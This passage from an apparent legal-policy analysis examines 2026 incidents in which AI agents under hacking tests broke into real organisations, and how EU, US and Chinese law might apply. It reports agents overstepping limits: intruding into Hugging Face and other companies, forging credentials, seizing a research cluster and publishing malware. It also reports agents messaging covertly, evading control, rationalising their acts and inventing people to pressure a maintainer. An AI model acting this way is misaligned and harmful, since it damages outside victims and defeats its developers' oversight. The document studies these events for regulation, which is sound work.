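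Even a well-drafted power of this kind addresses only some dangers. Like an EU recall, it does little about a model that people have already downloaded, and an order to an American company does nothing about Kimi K2.7. Export controls also apply only when there is a foreign recipient, so under Lutnick's letter Anthropic's American employees could have gone on running both models inside the company, even as agents working for days with little supervision.

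## The AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026

In July 2026, the month after the export order, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. No customer was using these agents, and nobody had told them to attack a real target.

Companies run such tests to find out what a model could do for an attacker. Typically, the agent gets an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and has to break into a practice target and find hidden text. The company usually switches off the filters that would block a customer's dangerous requests, because they would also hide what the model can do. Outsiders' safety then depends on the sandbox and on somebody watching it.

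### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, played a smaller part.

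The first signs appeared during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server, and one used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

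The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents that could not find an answer began searching other companies' systems for one. Using login details that Hugging Face customers had left exposed, they ran their own code on dozens of the platform's servers and took a limited amount of private data. One agent wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against its goal. Other agents refused to take part.

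Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the day the agents took control of one of its research clusters. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Anthropic's agents and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real systems belonging to three organisations. The agents had not broken out of the test environments, which an outside firm, Irregular, provided. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environments had internet access even though the instructions told the model that it had none.

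In four of the runs, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it identified the system as real, but this did not cause it to stop.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 computers ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used stolen credentials to enter that company's systems. Mythos 5 had reasoned earlier that publishing the program on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

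In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and tried to contact the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed the incidents to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The difference matters for regulation because the EU's rules for the most powerful models require providers to look for dangers like a model's recklessness, whereas any careful engineer could have checked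 for an open internet connection.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of declaring the incident on 28 July.

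### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover three topics, the first of which is security and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the other two were external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not say which companies had received the requests.

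Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it had judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

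The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission could have difficulty fining the two companies for the attacks themselves, because all the attacks they disclosed ended before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine providers. The duties had applied for a year by then, but a company could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive, which EU law generally forbids. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected.

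### Does the AI Act cover a test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until the provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act point out that both companies' incidents happened during testing.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial that a company runs outside a laboratory or simulation to check whether its system meets the Act's requirements. This definition fits an accident in a laboratory test badly, even though Hugging Face's servers were real, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic planned such a trial.

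A better argument for the Commission is that some of the models were already on the market.

| Model | Stage it had reached | Does Article 2(8) help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Internal, never meant for release | Probably, unless staff were also using it for ordinary work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public from 9 July, and used in the attack after that | Not much |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Both released, Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June | Depends on the date of each run |
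| Anthropic's research model | Internal | Probably, on the same condition as OpenAI's |

The companies could reply that they tested versions with reduced safeguards, which the public could not buy. This is unlikely to persuade the Commission, which judges a model by its underlying abilities and treats a provider's later versions as the same model. The reply is stronger for software built around a model than for the model itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol played a lesser part in the attack, and a case limited to it would leave out most of what happened.

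### The arguments over internal deployment

To apply the Act to the research model, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI had used the model inside the company. Lawyers call this internal deployment, though the Act does not use the term. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways the Act could cover it.

- The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, and its definition of this includes supplying the system "for own use". An American company that gives staff in its Paris office an agent it has built would fit.
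- It applies to providers that place a system on the market, which means supplying it for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. EU guidance on product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, which could include the provider's own business. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "market".
- It applies to deployers in the EU, and staff who use their employer's agent there are using it on the company's behalf.
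- It applies when people in the EU use a system's output. A company could run an agent in California, send the results to colleagues in Paris and still be covered.

Each of these requires some link to the EU, which may be one reason the Commission asked where the hacked organisations were. Their location alone would probably not be enough, because a company whose servers an agent attacks is not really using the agent's output.

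The main argument against covering internal deployment is that the Act treats models differently from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, with tools and an interface. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, so a laboratory could argue that it has no duties for a model it never sells. Pistillo responds that, under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent that can run code and open web pages is a system. He adds that the opposite reading would cover a company's weaker internal tools and leave out its most capable ones.

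A company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the preamble separates scientific research from research aimed at products. For guidance he looks to EU chemicals law, where scientific research means using less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to study how it works inside, but not a model that helps a company train its next product.

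Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the GDPR's description of scientific research does not mention scale. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, summarises the memo in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which accepts that the Commission may choose a broader definition.

OpenAI called its model a research prototype, but the company runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need, which looks more like product development than pure science. The agents also ended up on another company's servers, so the conditions were not controlled. Article 2(6) therefore probably does not exempt the tests.

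Article 2(8) might still exempt the test. On Pistillo's reading, it covers the period before any deployment, including internal deployment, and hacking tests are an obvious example of what companies do then. His case for applying the Act to internal deployment helps the Commission only if OpenAI was already using the research model for something else. If engineers had the model write ordinary company software on Monday and tested its hacking skills on Tuesday, the Act could apply from Monday on his reading, and Tuesday's test would no longer come before deployment. If they only trained and tested it, the exemption would still hold, however much damage the model did.

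### A failure of risk assessment

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument does not require the attack to be a "deployment", because Article 55's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including development before release. A company that sells GPT-5.6 must therefore have considered the dangers of developing it, including the danger of running it without filters near an internet connection. Pistillo points out that signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

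Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports. OpenAI monitored its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

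The companies can object that "systemic" risk means large-scale risk. Breaches involving a limited amount of private data from one platform and several hundred rows from another company's database are serious for the victims, but not for society as a whole. The Commission could answer that providers must assess what might happen, so they can break this duty even if the actual damage is small. Signatories of the Code must always assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and these attacks involved both.

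This argument works for models that reached the market, but not obviously for a research model that never did, since there is no marketed model whose life the assessment must cover. The Commission would have to treat the research model as part of the development of a later product, and OpenAI could dispute that by pointing out that it has locked the model away.

If Article 2(8) covers all of these tests, the Act has a strange gap, because it requires providers to test their most powerful models for hacking ability but would not regulate how safely they do so before release. Legislators had good reason to spare researchers the paperwork for every experiment, and in 2024 they could reasonably assume that a failed experiment would stay in the laboratory. A small amendment would close the gap. It could keep the exemption but require anyone who tests an agent built on a model trained with more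 than 10^25 FLOP to seal the sandbox, check the seal and monitor the test as it runs.

### What the hacked organisations can claim

Rights-based rules do little for Hugging Face, because data protection rights belong to people, not companies. No agent made a decision about anyone that they could contest under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the database that Opus 4.7 reached held personal data about people in the EU, those people would have rights, but the organisation that held the data would have to inform a regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach. It learned of the breach from Anthropic. It might then have to explain its own security to the regulator, since the agents got in by basic methods such as trying weak passwords.

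Neither the EU's nor Texas's list of banned uses names hacking, and the Texas ban on encouraging crime applies only if the company intended to encourage it.

Computer-crime law does apply to this kind of harm, but it also depends on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. No employee of either company seems to have intended to break into a real system. Some of the agents' written reasoning reads like an admission, but to use it as proof of intent, a court would have to treat it as the company's own state of mind. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI resumed its tests after staff had seen agents reach the internet. That shows OpenAI missed a warning, but it does not show that the company intended to enter Hugging Face's servers. The act also rules out claims for the negligent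 design of software.

Ordinary negligence law suits the facts better, because the test is whether the company took reasonable care. Outsiders usually struggle to find out what went wrong inside a company, but here both companies have published accounts of the precautions they failed to take. US courts generally don't accept a company's later improvements as proof that it was careless before, but that rule would not exclude evidence that an OpenAI team saw the warning signs in late May.

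The bigger obstacle is that many American courts refuse negligence damages for purely financial harm when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and a hacked company's main costs are investigators and staff time. A firm of 40 people might pay $90,000 for an investigation and lose $30,000 in sales while its website is down. Even if a court accepts the whole $120,000, it may find the firm a quarter to blame for a weak password and award $90,000. Legal fees could easily exceed that. The firm would also have to decide whether to sue the company that made the model, the company that ran the test environment or both, and each could blame the other for the open connection.

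The EU's new product liability directive makes software manufacturers liable without proof of fault for products they sell after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it will not help organisations that AI agents attack.

Most victims also have to learn of the attack before they can sue, which is one of Shavell's reasons for setting rules in advance. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents hacked would probably never have known that they had grounds to sue, or whom to sue.

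No hacked organisation is confirmed to have sued. Bot Mutiny refers to a "Hugging Face lawsuit", but it is unclear who sued whom or on what grounds. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for working with it.

The next case may be easier to win, because a company whose agents escaped from a test in 2027 could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen such an escape. After the two announcements, Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, advised clients that "the risk is no longer hypothetical".

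### Did California require a report?

The attacks match two kinds of conduct that California's SB 53 names in its definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. These facts are the basis for the view, reported by Pho, that SB 53 did not cover the incidents.

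It is less clear whether the duty to report a model that deceives its developer applies. OpenAI's agents passed messages through channels the company had not authorised and forged administrator credentials. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to provoke hacking of practice targets, and the unauthorised messages had already begun during training. OpenAI also called the episode a "warning shot" about loss of control.

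OpenAI could reply that getting past a technical barrier is not deception, and that one contained incident did not raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to trigger the duty to report. A court might accept this, although forging credentials is hard to describe as anything but deception. A cautious company would have filed a report anyway, since filing costs little and the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The argument for a report is weaker in Anthropic's case, because its models seem to have been mistaken themselves more than they misled the company.

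The reports are confidential, so it is unknown whether either company filed one. California may also have learned of the incidents from the companies' summaries on internal use.

If the duty applied, the deadline was 15 days after discovery. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so it would have had until 4 August. Anthropic would have had until 8 August. Both companies had published their accounts by their deadlines. The 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident, so the duty would not have shortened the months between Anthropic's first incident in April and the review that found it.

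New York's shorter deadline would not change much, because it would still be unclear whether a similar attack had to be reported at all.

### The same test in China

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing ran the same test and its agents broke into a software platform in Hangzhou. China's rules for AI services would not apply, because they cover only services for the public. The 2026 document on agents is not binding. The ethics committee would have reviewed a plan for a hacking test in a sealed sandbox and probably approved it, since the plan would not have mentioned an escape.

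Other laws would apply after the attack. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks, whether or not AI was involved. The platform in Hangzhou would have to report the attack if the damage was serious enough. The laboratory might have to report it too if the agents had taken over part of its own network, as they did at OpenAI. The platform could sue the laboratory, and under the Supreme People's Court's guidance a judge would ask whether the laboratory could have foreseen and controlled the danger. The police could investigate, but they would face the same question of whose intent counts.

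Officials might learn of the attack sooner than in California, because the duty to report depends on what happened to the network, not the number of deaths. But they would have no power under the AI service rules to order better sandboxes before the next test.

### Disclosure without a legal duty

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from disclosures that no AI law clearly required.

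| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | What AI law required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the hacked organisations | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion | From 27 July, three days after finding the incidents | Nothing specific |
| Tell the public | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August | 30 July | Nothing specific |
| Report to a regulator | Gave the AI Office documents voluntarily | Same | Disputed in the EU, doubtful in California |
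| Get an outside review | METR and Redwood Research published theirs on 26 August | Planned a review by METR | Nothing until the Illinois audits in 2028 |
| Answer the Commission's requests | Replied | Replied | A duty since 2 August, if the Act applies |

The companies also changed how they test. OpenAI now requires monitoring of every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, confirm that each task can be solved, and stop any run that goes beyond its limits. It also wants testers to write those limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because a model told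 "you do not have internet access" may conclude that whatever it finds is part of the exercise.

These measures are more specific than anything in the AI Act or the state laws, but a company can drop them when a competitor gets ahead. California law lets large developers make them binding. If a developer writes the 30-minute rule into its published safety framework and then ignores it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Including the rule would be voluntary, and a company's lawyers might well advise against it.

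Voluntary disclosure also depends on what happens to the companies that disclose. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and it urged other companies to search their records, though no AI law clearly requires them to. If the Commission's first large fine falls on two companies that reported their own incidents, a third may decide not to search its old test logs thoroughly. The two companies should still not be let off, since their agents broke into other people's systems. The Commission could reduce the problem by fining companies more heavily for concealing an incident than for the incident itself, and by publishing in advance how much it will lower a fine for a company that finds an incident itself, tells the victims within a few days and hands over its records.
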